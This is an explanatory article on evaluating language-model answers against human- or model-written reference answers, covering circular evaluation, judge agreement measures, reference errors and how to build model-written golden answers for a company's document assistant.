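# Evaluating AI answers with one reference answer or none: model-written golden answers and circular evaluation

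## What a reference answer does, and what is lost without one

Evaluating a language model usually means giving it a set of questions and marking its answers. If the questions are multiple choice, a short program can compare the model's choices with a stored key. But most people use these models for answers in free text, where two correct answers may share hardly any words, so someone has to judge whether each answer is right. Evaluators usually do this by comparing it with a *reference answer*, also called a golden answer, which they treat as correct. For a long time people wrote reference answers themselves, but evaluators now often ask a strong language model to write them, to mark the answers, or both. This saves a lot of labour but makes the score harder to interpret, because a high score may mean that the answers are good or only that related models agree with each other.

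### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a company has built an assistant to answer employees' questions from its internal documents. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the documents for passages that look relevant and puts them into a language model's prompt along with the question. Before release, the company wants to know how often the assistant is right, so someone writes 200 test questions. One is "How long does an employee have to file a travel expense claim?" The reference answer, from the finance handbook, is "30 days from the end of the trip".

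The assistant is the *candidate*, the system under evaluation, and it replies, "You should submit it within a month of getting back." A second language model, the *judge*, receives the question, the reference and the reply, and marks the reply right or wrong. Here it has to decide whether a month is close enough to 30 days, and marking free text involves many small decisions like this. The score is the share of the 200 replies that the judge marks right.

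*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) is a public benchmark with nearly this design. It used language models to generate about 500,000 documents for an invented technology company, including chat messages, emails and support tickets, and then 500 questions about them. Each question comes with a gold answer, a list of the separate facts that a complete answer contains and, where applicable, the identifiers of the documents containing the answer.

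In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) write the marking step as *V* = *J*(*x*, *a*, *r*), where *V* is the verdict, *J* the judge, *x* the question, *a* the candidate's answer and *r* the reference. This is *reference-based* marking. In *reference-free* marking, the judge has only *x* and *a*.

A judge with a reference answer mainly has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, whereas a judge without one has to know the answer already or work it out. If it can't do either, it has little to go on except how the reply reads. Under the marking prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge should pass an answer only if it is "semantically equivalent" to the reference, and should not rely on outside knowledge. A judge that follows such a prompt will fail a correct answer whenever the reference is wrong.

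### Ground truth and the answer that stands for it

*Ground truth* is what is correct, whether or not anyone has written it down. A reference answer is someone's record of it. People often use the two terms interchangeably. *Evaluating quality and reliability in generated outputs*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines ground truth data as data "known to be accurate", but a file of golden answers may contain errors.

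Suppose finance extended the filing deadline to 45 days last spring and nobody updated the handbook. The ground truth is now 45 days, but the reference answer is still 30. An assistant that finds the announcement answers correctly and loses the mark, while one that finds only the old handbook earns the mark with a wrong answer.

Ian Soboroff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works on the evaluation of search engines, where the answer key lists which documents are relevant to each query. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, writes that any comparison with a key measures "with respect to the answer key, not with respect to the universe". Only the evaluator's decision makes the key the standard, since the same arithmetic could be used to score the human assessor against the search engine's output.

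The key therefore sets a ceiling. No system can score higher than the key, and a system better than the key loses marks wherever their answers differ. If 20 of the company's 200 reference answers are wrong, an assistant that answers every question correctly scores 90%. Human keys also set a ceiling, but Soboroff accepts it because search systems are meant to match human judgement. When a model writes the key, the ceiling is that model's own performance, which Soboroff regards as the critical flaw in model-written keys.

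### One right answer, several, or none on record

The question about the filing deadline has one right answer. So do the questions that Sun and colleagues label "constrained", where several documents look relevant but only one fits the question's qualifiers. A reference is most useful for questions like these, because any answer that conflicts with a correct reference is wrong.

Now suppose the question is what went wrong in last year's office move. Two good replies could pick different incidents and put them in a different order, but a reference can record only one of them. Sun and colleagues include a few "high level" questions like this, where different sets of documents may each support a complete and correct answer. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues faced the same problem in 2002, when they proposed an automatic score for machine translation in *BLEU*. They noted that a sentence typically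 has many "perfect" translations, and they allowed several references for each sentence. The score depends on the number of references. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same translations by one human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two.

For such cases, AWS recommends a looser kind of reference that lists the facts a correct response must contain, in any wording. This allows for differences in phrasing, but is less useful for judging a good answer that relies on different facts. For some requests, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, no list of facts would settle what counts as good.

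Sometimes there is no reference answer. The company's employees will ask the live assistant thousands of questions that someone at the company could answer but nobody has written an answer to. In other cases nobody knows the answer. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. With no reference to compare against, their automatic checks aim only to rule out false answers, and human experts have to confirm the answers that pass. They therefore call the checks "validators" rather than judges.

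Sun and colleagues include 20 questions whose answers are not in the documents. These questions still have a correct response, which is to report that the information is not there.

### Why reference answers are scarce

The most obvious drawback of reference answers is the expert time they take. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write business and finance questions with full worked answers, and each pair took about an hour to create, clean and verify. At that rate, the company's 200 questions would take one specialist five working weeks. Search evaluation is similarly slow. Soboroff reports that six contractors at NIST take two to four weeks to judge the documents for one typical task, not counting the time needed to train them and write the software they use.

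Reference answers are harder to get for private documents, and money only partly solves the problem. Public benchmarks draw mostly on sources such as Wikipedia, web pages and scientific articles, so none of them covers this company's expense rules, and the employees who know the rules have other work to do. *A Systematic Framework for Enterprise Knowledge Retrieval* (2025) calls manual labelling at scale "prohibitive" for technical documentation. Instead, a model scored how well each passage matched each query, and passages above a threshold counted as relevant. The paper advises caution about the absolute figures but treats comparisons between systems as valid. Those comparisons are valid only if the labelling model's mistakes affect all the systems equally, and they may not if one system resembles the labelling model more than the others do.

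Some questions, like those of Nie and colleagues, are too hard for the available experts to answer, so even a larger budget might not produce a reference answer.

### From word overlap to model judges

The earliest automatic scores automated only the comparison and still relied on references written by people. Papineni and colleagues at IBM developed BLEU because human evaluations of translation could take weeks or months, too slow for developers who changed their systems daily. BLEU counts the words and short runs of words that a translation shares with the human references. *ROUGE* (2004) applied the same idea to summaries, comparing them with ideal summaries written by people. Counting words works poorly when a correct answer can be phrased in many ways. The assistant's reply about filing "within a month of getting back" shares only the word "of" with the reference, "30 days from the end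 of the trip", while the wrong answer "60 days from the end of the trip" shares seven of the reference's eight words.

Language models offered a way to compare meanings instead. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge chatbots, either by choosing the better of two answers or by scoring a single answer. Their test, MT-Bench, has 80 human-written two-turn questions in eight categories, and most of the questions have no reference. On maths and reasoning questions, GPT-4 could follow a candidate's mistake and pass a wrong solution, even to a problem it solved correctly when asked separately. Zheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 answer the question on its own first, then put that answer into the judging prompt as the reference. The maths and reasoning part of MT-Bench, 40 questions if each turn counts as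 one, came with GPT-4's references by default, and Krumdick and colleagues later found errors in a good number of them. GPT-4 was also one of the six models the study compared.

### Four roles, and when an evaluation is circular

An evaluation has four roles: the *question writer*, the *reference writer*, the *judge* and the *candidate*. People or models can fill any of the first three. In the maths and reasoning part of MT-Bench, people wrote the questions, while GPT-4 wrote the references, judged the answers and was also a candidate.

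An evaluation is *circular* when the standard and the thing it measures come from the same model or the same *family*, so that agreement between them counts as quality. A family is a set of models from one developer that share a lineage of architecture, data or training. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates circularity with BM25, a long-established formula for ranking search results. If evaluators declared the top ten documents that BM25 returns to be the relevant ones, BM25 would score perfectly on its first ten results, and nobody would believe the score. Soboroff says such a test measures how similar the system is to the model that wrote the answer key, rather than how good it is.

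Some combinations of roles are worse than others.

| Roles filled by one model or family | Circular? | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reference writer and candidate | Yes | The candidate gets credit for repeating its own or a relative's answer, right or wrong |
| Judge and candidate | Yes | The judge may accept mistakes that it would make itself, and may favour its own answers (*self-preference*) |
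| Reference writer, judge and candidate | Yes, at every step | Nothing from outside the family bears on what counts as correct |
| Question writer and candidate | In part | The marking can be independent, but the choice of questions may suit the candidate |
| Reference writer and judge | Not if the candidate is unrelated | The judge is a poor check on the reference, since it is likely to share the reference's mistakes |
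| Question writer with reference writer or judge | Not if the candidate is unrelated | One misreading of a document can affect both the question and the marking |

A circular score can still be accurate. If the same model wrote both the reference and the candidate answer, and the reference gives the right expense deadline, then a candidate that matches it is also right. But the score would be just as high if both answers gave the same wrong deadline, so a high score alone doesn't show that the candidate is correct.

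*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on automatic evaluation of reports, points out that circularity can arise by accident, through a shared underlying model or merely a similar prompt. For example, a company that has a contract with one AI supplier may well use that supplier's models for the assistant, the references and the judge simply because they are available. Even when different models fill these roles, Dietz and colleagues count an evaluation as circular if the judge's output influences how developers design or train the candidate, since the candidate then comes to fit the judge.

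### Measuring how well a judge marks

To find out whether a judge deserves trust, an evaluator can have people mark some of the same answers. Say the company's own staff mark 100 of the assistant's replies, with these results:

| | Judge says right | Judge says wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human says right** | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| **Human says wrong** | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

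The two agree on 65 + 15 = 80 answers, or 80%. That sounds respectable until one asks how much agreement would come about by luck. The humans pass 70% of the answers and the judge passes 80%. If the judge handed out its passes at random, both would say "right" on 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% of answers and both would say "wrong" on 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%, which makes 62% agreement with no skill involved. *Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the judge actually fills:

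kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed every answer would agree with these humans 70% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

Kappa does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, so two error rates are also needed. The *false-negative rate* is the share of right answers that the judge fails, here 5 of 70, or 7%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it passes, here 15 of 30, or 50%. As a result, the judge gives the assistant a score of 80%, when the humans would have given it 70%. If the humans had instead marked 80 answers right and 20 wrong, and the judge had failed 15 of the right ones and passed 5 of the wrong ones, agreement would still be 80%, but the judge's score would be 70% and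 the humans' 80%.

All of these figures treat the human marks as correct, but people are sometimes unsure or disagree. Krumdick and colleagues collected three expert marks for every answer and set aside the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Nobody can fill in the table for unsolved questions, so Nie and colleagues measured their validators on different questions, taken from a hard exam with known answers.

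## Grading against a single reference answer

An evaluator who has a reference answer for every question still has to decide how to mark against it. What a mismatch means depends on whether the reference is the only acceptable answer. The evaluator then chooses a marker, which may be a string comparison, a program or a language model, and writes its instructions. After marking, the answers marked wrong need to be checked again.

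### Whether the reference is the only right answer

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) describes the problem in terms of sets. Let *A* be the set of all correct answers to a question and *R* the candidate's response. The evaluator wants to know whether *R* belongs to *A*, but a judge using a single correct reference checks only whether *R* means the same as that one member of *A*. The two tests are guaranteed to agree only if every correct answer means the same as the reference.

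Every correct answer to a question about the company's expense deadline is equivalent to the reference, but correct answers about what went wrong in last year's office move can describe different problems. Suppose the reference reads "The lifts failed on the first morning and the phones were down until Wednesday", and the assistant replies that forty desks went to the wrong floor and the movers lost two crates of files. Both accounts are true, but a judge that passes only answers equivalent to the reference has to fail the reply.

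Grading factual questions can go wrong in the same way. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the example "What is the largest city in Ohio?" The dataset's references are all spellings of Cleveland, which is no longer the largest, so the correct answer, Columbus, is marked wrong. For another question, about where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from, the reference is Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne. The answer "Melbourne" is marked wrong, although human annotators accepted it.

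Some of these problems can be fixed before marking starts. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. They dropped questions that were ambiguous or whose sources gave different answers, and corrected dates that were more or less precise than the question required. They also added acceptable ranges to numerical references. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the reference is 33.7738, and any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 counts as correct. Adding the ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

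### Choosing the marker

Exact matching suits multiple-choice questions but does badly even on short free-text answers. In a pilot by Feng and colleagues, human annotators judged 115 answers correct and 26 wrong. Exact matching rejected 48 of the correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepted any answer containing a reference answer, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two wrong ones.

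These losses vary from model to model, so they also change rankings. *BERT-as-a-Judge* tested 36 models on 15 tasks with a rule-based marker, which looked for the words "Final answer:" and compared whatever followed with the reference. On maths questions, it understated the accuracy of Llama-3 70B by 30.4 percentage points, almost entirely because the marker could not find answers that were not in the requested format. Gemma-3 27B used the format on questions about a passage but still lost 28.7 points because its wordy answers did not match the short references. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B dropped 18 places. All these figures are relative to the judgements of a language model that had the reference in its prompt and agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time.

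In mathematics, a program can often recognise that two expressions are equal. Sometimes a program does better by ignoring the reference. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for any graph (a network of points and lines) that contains a cycle. Checking the candidate's graph for a cycle is easy. Deciding whether it has the same structure as the reference graph is a hard computational problem, and a mismatch would not show that the answer is wrong.

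Most other free text needs a language model as the judge, but a small model can be enough if the prompt includes the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues compared judges on MATH, a set of competition problems, using Scott's pi, which measures agreement corrected for chance, much as kappa does. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference.

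### Writing the instruction

Marking instructions have to cover the cases that the reference leaves open. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) gives the judge the reference and a list of other acceptable answers, each of which earns full credit. Its instructions allow different wording, different number formats and extra details that don't contradict the answer. A response that offers several possible answers without choosing one is marked wrong.

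To find which cases needed rules, Haas and colleagues had a model mark each response ten times, with settings that made its verdicts vary, and then read the responses whose marks differed most. Some responses gave the right answer and then added information or corrected the question. Others gave a number close to the reference, such as 180 stars an hour instead of 200. Others hedged or claimed the information did not exist. An evaluator can do the same with a few dozen responses before marking the full set. For the expense question, the evaluator might specify in the instruction that "a month" counts as 30 days but that an answer counting from the date of purchase is wrong.

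### Reading the answers marked wrong

Even a careful judge with a clear instruction can fail right answers when the reference is incomplete. Feng and colleagues had a judge mark 624 answers to open-ended factual questions as right or wrong against lists of references, and compared its marks with those of human annotators. The judge passed 5 wrong answers and failed 66 right ones. Most of those 66 errors occurred where the references were incomplete.

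They then looked at 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels counted as incorrect but their own annotators judged factually correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges given only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.291 to 0.339, while judges given retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780. The answers were the same, so the low scores came largely from the information the judges were given.

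In a larger sample from the same dataset, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. Rechecking failed answers therefore uncovers far more grading mistakes per hour than rechecking passed ones. But correcting only the mistaken fails makes the score too high. Suppose the judge passes 160 of the company's 200 replies and fails 40, with errors at these rates. Then 12 of the failed replies are right and about 6 of the passed ones are wrong. Correcting only the 12 raises the score from 80% to 86%, but the true score is about 83%.

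One-sided errors can also distort decisions that rely on the marks. Feng and colleagues studied systems that withhold an answer when the model's confidence in it is too low. In their pilot, they used exact-match marks to choose how to adjust the model's stated confidence. With a threshold of 0.8, the adjusted systems accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than the unadjusted ones, and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. On a fresh set of questions, the overall disadvantage was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

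### When a reference helps the judge and when it misleads

The obvious response to an incomplete reference is to give the judge more information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what a judge saw and kept everything else as constant as they could. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty items the judge catches and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. In one task, the judge had to tell correct answers from invented ones for short questions with a single correct answer each. In the other, it had to find the sentences in news summaries that misreported the article, and the reference was a summary written by a person.

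| What the judge saw besides the text it was marking | Short questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Reference only | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source only | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Source and reference | 0.903 | 0.618 |

The reference helped a great deal on the short questions, but Kumar and colleagues point out that part of the gain comes from how the test was built. The correct answers repeat the reference, so the judge can accept them by matching the text, and it wrongly flagged only 4.4% of them. A real candidate would put its correct answers in its own words. Kumar and colleagues consider the share of invented answers caught a fairer comparison. The judge caught 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the source, a much smaller advantage.

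Giving the judge a reference summary as well as the article raised the share of correct sentences it flagged as errors in the news summaries from 31% to 70%. Two people summarising an article will choose different details, so a faithful sentence often has no counterpart in the reference, and the judge reported such sentences as unsupported even when the article supported them. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding a passage in a long one, though they did not test this. The result comes from one dataset and one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but two repeat runs gave nearly the same figures.

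### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge can rely too much on the reference, but it can also disregard it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested for this by replacing correct references with false ones. Each false reference was either a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name, or a plausible wrong answer written by GPT-5. Each question had two full-sentence answers, one agreeing with the original reference and one with the false replacement. A judge that follows its reference should pass the answer that matches the reference it currently has and fail the other.

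The test covered thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, with questions from four datasets. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random replacements and from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible ones. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any dataset.

The judges seem to have been able to compare an answer with a reference, but not to have relied on the reference when it contradicted what they had learned in training. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the replacement, which removed that contradiction, the loss nearly vanished. Losses were larger when the replacement was a famous name, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. In one case the false reference gave Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* as Bing Russell, an actor. The judge wrote that the reference was incorrect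 and that the answer should be Shere Khan, and it marked an answer wrong that matched the reference exactly.

Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss on SciQ with random replacements from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. *Task Matters* (2025) also found, in a small check against human markers, that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge, and warns that stronger models may not solve the problem. The evidence for that warning is indirect, since it comes from GPT-5.2's performance on other tasks when a prompt contradicts the model's own knowledge. GPT-5's results as a judge are more encouraging. Anyone using a different judge can check it by running the swap test on a few dozen questions.

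Lee and colleagues treat every override as a fault, because a judge's job in this kind of marking is to apply the reference. That is clearly right when the reference is correct and the judge's knowledge is out of date, or when the answer depends on a company's own rules. Overrides can also make the evaluation circular. A reference written by a person brings in information from outside the model family. If the judge overrides it, a candidate from the same family that makes the same mistake as the judge can get credit for it, even though the correct answer was in the prompt.

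But references are sometimes wrong, and then overriding might save a correct answer. Every replacement in the swap test was false, so its results also show how often that happens. These are the shares of answers that three judges passed on SciQ with random false references:

| Answer | GPT-4o | Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the false reference | 14% | 93% | 99% |
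| Gives the true answer | 15% | 76% | 8% |

GPT-5 followed the reference. GPT-4o marked nearly every answer wrong, including the true ones, so its overrides of the reference led it to accept very few true answers. The Qwen model accepted most of the true answers but also nearly all the false ones. An evaluator can't rely on a judge to ignore only the bad references.

Feng and colleagues use the judge's knowledge in a more controlled way. Their judge records in separate entries whether the answer matches a reference, whether retrieved evidence supports it and, only if neither settles the matter, whether it is correct according to the judge's own knowledge. When the judge marked an answer correct on that last basis, annotators agreed 95% of the time, but these cases made up only about 2% of the answers. The questions covered general knowledge, and a judge's own knowledge would help much less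 with a company's expense rules. Even there, the separate entries let a person find the cases where the judge and the reference disagree.

### Credit for looking like the reference

A reference written in full sentences has a layout, a vocabulary and often a method of solution that the evaluator didn't mean to reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, describe two resulting biases. *Format bias* favors answers that superficially resemble the reference, and *solution fixation bias* favors the reference's approach over valid alternatives.

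To test for them in mathematics, they took flawed solutions to olympiad problems and had a model rewrite them, either in the style of the official solution or with its theorems and methods. They instructed the model to keep every error in the same step. They then counted how often a judge that had located the error in the original missed it in the rewritten version. GPT-4o-mini missed it in 55% of cases after a change of style, against a baseline of 8% for unaltered solutions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, missed it in 27% of cases after a change of style and 47% after a change of method, against a baseline of 11%.

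Only part of this is due to the reference. In a broader test on pairs of answers, Li and colleagues rewrote the worse answer of each pair to resemble the reference, then ran the judges with and without the reference. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 picked the better answer in 69.2% of the original pairs and 59.7% of the altered ones, so the rewriting alone made the worse answers more convincing. Showing it the reference raised accuracy on the original pairs to 74.0% but lowered it on the altered pairs to 58.1%. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the reference raised accuracy by 0.6 points on the original pairs and lowered it by 4.5 on the altered ones.

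In the experiments, flawed answers scored higher when they resembled the reference. The experiments don't directly measure how much a correct answer's score drops when it uses a different method, although the office-move example suggests that it would drop. When a model writes the references, answers from models in the same family probably benefit most, because they are likely to share its layout and usual methods.

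### Better references and more evidence

The simplest improvement is a list of accepted answers, which Chandak and colleagues recommend for new benchmarks. It works well for names, units and spellings. But the Ohio question already had a list of references, and every entry named Cleveland. Feng and colleagues checked the reference lists for 52 questions in their pilot and found 11 partly wrong. A longer list helps only if someone adds different answers as well as different wordings, and removes outdated ones.

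For open questions, the list of required facts that AWS recommends also gives the judge less style to reward than a reference paragraph does, whether a person or a model writes the reference. The list also shows when an answer is incomplete. One reference that Feng and colleagues checked gave only the end point of a river, though the question asked for both its source and its end. The list should contain only what every good answer needs. For the office move, the company could list the known problems and require any two, rather than the two that the reference's writer thought of.

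The judge can also see source evidence. For single-answer questions, Feng and colleagues added a short note of facts retrieved from Wikipedia to the references. A model wrote the search queries from the question alone, so the candidate's answer could not influence what the search found. On answers that the dataset counted as incorrect, the judges' average error fell from 0.316–0.346 to 0.232–0.285. On their own short questions, Kumar and colleagues found that the reference alone did slightly better than the reference and source together, but their references were correct by design, so there were no errors for the source to correct. Where many answers are acceptable, as with the news summaries, their results support giving the judge the source without the reference.

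A judge may not need the whole source to find errors. Kumar and colleagues had a judge check answers from retrieval-augmented assistants using only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, but raised somewhat more false alarms.

Evidence can be wrong or badly worded too. One of the Wikipedia notes listed a gale as forces 8 and 9 on the Beaufort scale, so the judge accepted the answer "9" when the reference was 8, which is correct. And if the company gives its judge the outdated handbook page alongside the reference taken from it, both will contain the same wrong deadline. Whoever assembles the evidence therefore has to search afresh rather than just reuse the page the reference came from.

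## Having a strong model write the golden answer

When nobody has written reference answers, an evaluator can ask a strong model for them. The quickest way is to paste in each question and save the reply, but then the scores of the models being tested depend on how often they agree with one model's unaided opinion. A more careful evaluator starts with real users' questions and gives the strong model information that the tested models lack. They then sample several answers to each question, keep those that agree with one another, and record where each came from.

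### Start with questions that people ask

A model can write the questions too, but they won't resemble real ones. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared generated questions with students' questions for a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty. They used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and collected 322 more by asking students what they had recently needed to know. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. One generated question asked, in a full sentence, about the administrative requirements for next semester's registration, while a typical student question was "Timetable?"

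Depending on its settings, the chatbot's search tool put the right page among its top five results for 82–90% of the generated questions, but for only 53–55% of the student questions that had a right page. Almost half of all the student questions (49%) had no right page, because they needed live or personal information or were too vague. Every generated question has a right page, since the generator starts from one.

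The company could take its questions from emails to the finance team or, like Kucia and Gawlik, run a survey before launch. It should keep the questions that its documents can't answer and give each one a reference answer that describes the right response, such as referring the employee to finance. Real questions take more work, because someone has to find the passage that answers each one. Kucia and Gawlik needed two annotators who knew the documents well. Kucia and Gawlik still recommend generated questions as a second test, to cover pages that few people ask about.

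### Choose an outside writer and give it the source

The reference writer should not be a candidate or come from the same family as one, since that would make the evaluation circular. It also needs an advantage over the candidates, such as more attempts at each question or a tool they lack, like a program for calculations. The most useful advantage is usually the source itself. The company's assistant has to find the right passage among thousands of documents, but the evaluator can put that passage in the reference writer's prompt.

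Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, used GPT-5 to write the golden answers for BRIGHT-PRO, a benchmark that tests search tools on difficult questions from Stack Exchange. Human experts split each question into the points that a good answer should cover, usually three or four, and collected passages supporting each point. GPT-5 then wrote one reference answer per question from the points and passages, with instructions to use only those passages, cover every point and cite the supporting documents. The candidates had only the question and a search tool.

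Requiring citations makes the references much easier to check. For a sample of 40 questions, the experts also wrote answers from scratch, and one of the paper's authors rated both sets without knowing which was which. GPT-5's answers averaged 4.85 out of 5 for overall quality, and the experts' answers averaged 4.90. That is encouraging, but one person rating 40 answers could easily miss an occasional factual error.

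### Why the source is worth more than a stronger model

The company could give an ordinary model the source or ask a much stronger model without it. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) measured how much a source improves the same model's answers. Two models with 8 billion parameters answered questions about 20 research papers, and their answers were scored from 0 to 1 by word overlap with a reference. With the paper in the prompt, Llama-3.1's score rose from 0.148 to 0.764 and Qwen3's from 0.157 to 0.701. The gap would be smaller for general knowledge, since these questions were meant to be answerable only from the paper.

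Cho and colleagues didn't test a much stronger model without the papers. It would probably score above 0.15, because it could work out or guess some answers. But a company's expense deadline is an arbitrary choice. Without the announcement, a stronger model can't work out whether finance picked 30 days or 45, and can only make a more convincing guess.

Extra attempts are also a weak substitute. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Taking the most common answer to each question raised its accuracy from 34.2% to only 36.9%.

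A reference written by a model with no advantage over the judge can even make the marking worse. In *REVISEVAL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to pick the correct answer from pairs of answers to hard science questions. It was right 69.4% of the time without a reference, but only 60.3% when it first answered the question itself and used that answer as the reference. Zheng and colleagues had introduced the same technique for maths problems that the judge could solve. On harder questions, the judge may reject a correct answer because it differs from the judge's own wrong answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also points out this danger.

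Another benefit of the source is that it comes from outside the models. A stronger model may have learned the same misconceptions as the candidates, but the finance team's announcement doesn't depend on what any model learned. The writer's ability still matters when the passages are long or hard to interpret, so the best choice is a strong model that has the source.

### Sample several answers and keep those that agree

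A model can misread even a clear passage, so the evaluator should ask for several answers. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) describes a protocol, mainly for competition maths, that samples 16 answers to a question and expands to 64 if fewer than 80% of them agree. Simple questions with a source need fewer answers.

Suppose an employee asks, "deadline travel expenses?" The evaluator searches the company's documents afresh and finds last spring's announcement, which replaced the rule in the handbook:

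> Employees must file travel expense claims within 45 days of the end of the trip. For trips that ended before 1 April, the limit remains 30 days.

The writer receives the question and this passage, and gives three answers:

- 45 days from the end of the trip.
- Within 45 days after the trip ends.
- 30 days from the end of the trip.

Two of the three answers mean the same thing, which is 67% agreement. The evaluator's threshold is 80%, so the filter doesn't accept an answer, and the model generates seven more. All seven give 45 days, so nine of the ten agree and the filter keeps "45 days from the end of the trip". The other answer came from the rule for trips before 1 April, which doesn't affect anyone filing a claim today.

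If the ten answers had split evenly, the question should have gone to a person. Questions that the writer answers inconsistently are probably harder for the candidates too, so dropping them, though easier, would make every candidate look better.

Agreement among a model's answers is also weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. Bahuguna grouped the science questions by how often a model's answers agreed. In the highest-agreement group, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Both models are small and answered without a source, but larger models can also agree on wrong answers.

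Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, studied cases where most of a model's answers to a question were wrong. They simulated how much agreement would arise if the model merely had a fixed tendency towards certain wrong answers on each question. For GPT-4.1 on the same science questions, this tendency accounted for 81–93% of the observed agreement. A model with such a tendency will keep giving the same wrong answer however often the evaluator asks, so the filter catches occasional slips but not consistent mistakes. If the evaluator had supplied the old handbook page, all ten answers would probably have said 30 days.

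### Store the answer apart from its reasoning

The evaluator can now save the record:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | "deadline travel expenses?" |
| Reference answer | 45 days from the end of the trip |
| Source | Finance announcement, with its date, document number and the passage quoted above |
| Agreement | 9 of 10 answers |
| Reasoning | The writer's explanation, which the judge never sees |
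| Writer | Model name, exact version and date of the run |
| Prompt and settings | The full prompt and the sampling settings |

The reasoning has its own field because the judge needs only the answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* prompts the judge to disregard the candidate's reasoning when marking. Including the writer's reasoning in the reference might lead the judge to compare methods and style as well. One way to separate the reasoning from the answer is to ask for structured output. *DARC* (2026) does this when a model writes questions and answers from a document, requiring all reasoning to go in a field called "analysis". The evaluator should keep the reasoning field, since it helps a person find out why a reference is wrong.

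The other fields let someone repeat or correct the work. Suppliers update their models, so the same prompt may produce a different reference next year. *MIRA-Math* (2026), a maths benchmark, publishes its model identifiers, timestamps, prompts, settings and raw transcripts for this reason. When finance next changes the deadline, the company can also use the recorded source to find every reference that depends on the announcement.

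Anyone comparing results also needs to know which set of references produced them. In *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026), swapping one human reference for another turned a statistically significant win in Hindi into a nonsignificant loss. That study compared two rounds of human annotation, so the effect may be larger or smaller with model-written references.

### Choose a form for the answer

"45 days from the end of the trip" is the simplest kind of golden answer. If the employee had asked how to claim travel expenses, the answer would have several parts, and the evaluator could store it in other ways.

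| Form | What the evaluator stores | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | "45 days from the end of the trip" | Questions with one right answer | Has no room for other correct answers |
| Full model answer | A few paragraphs explaining how to claim | Explanations, where the judge needs to see what good coverage looks like | The judge may reward the writer's style and choice of details |
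| Required facts | The deadline, the form to use, who approves the claim | Long answers that people can organise in many ways | Someone has to decide which facts count |
| Adapted reference | The candidate's own reply, with its mistakes corrected | Open requests with many good answers | The candidate's mistakes may survive |

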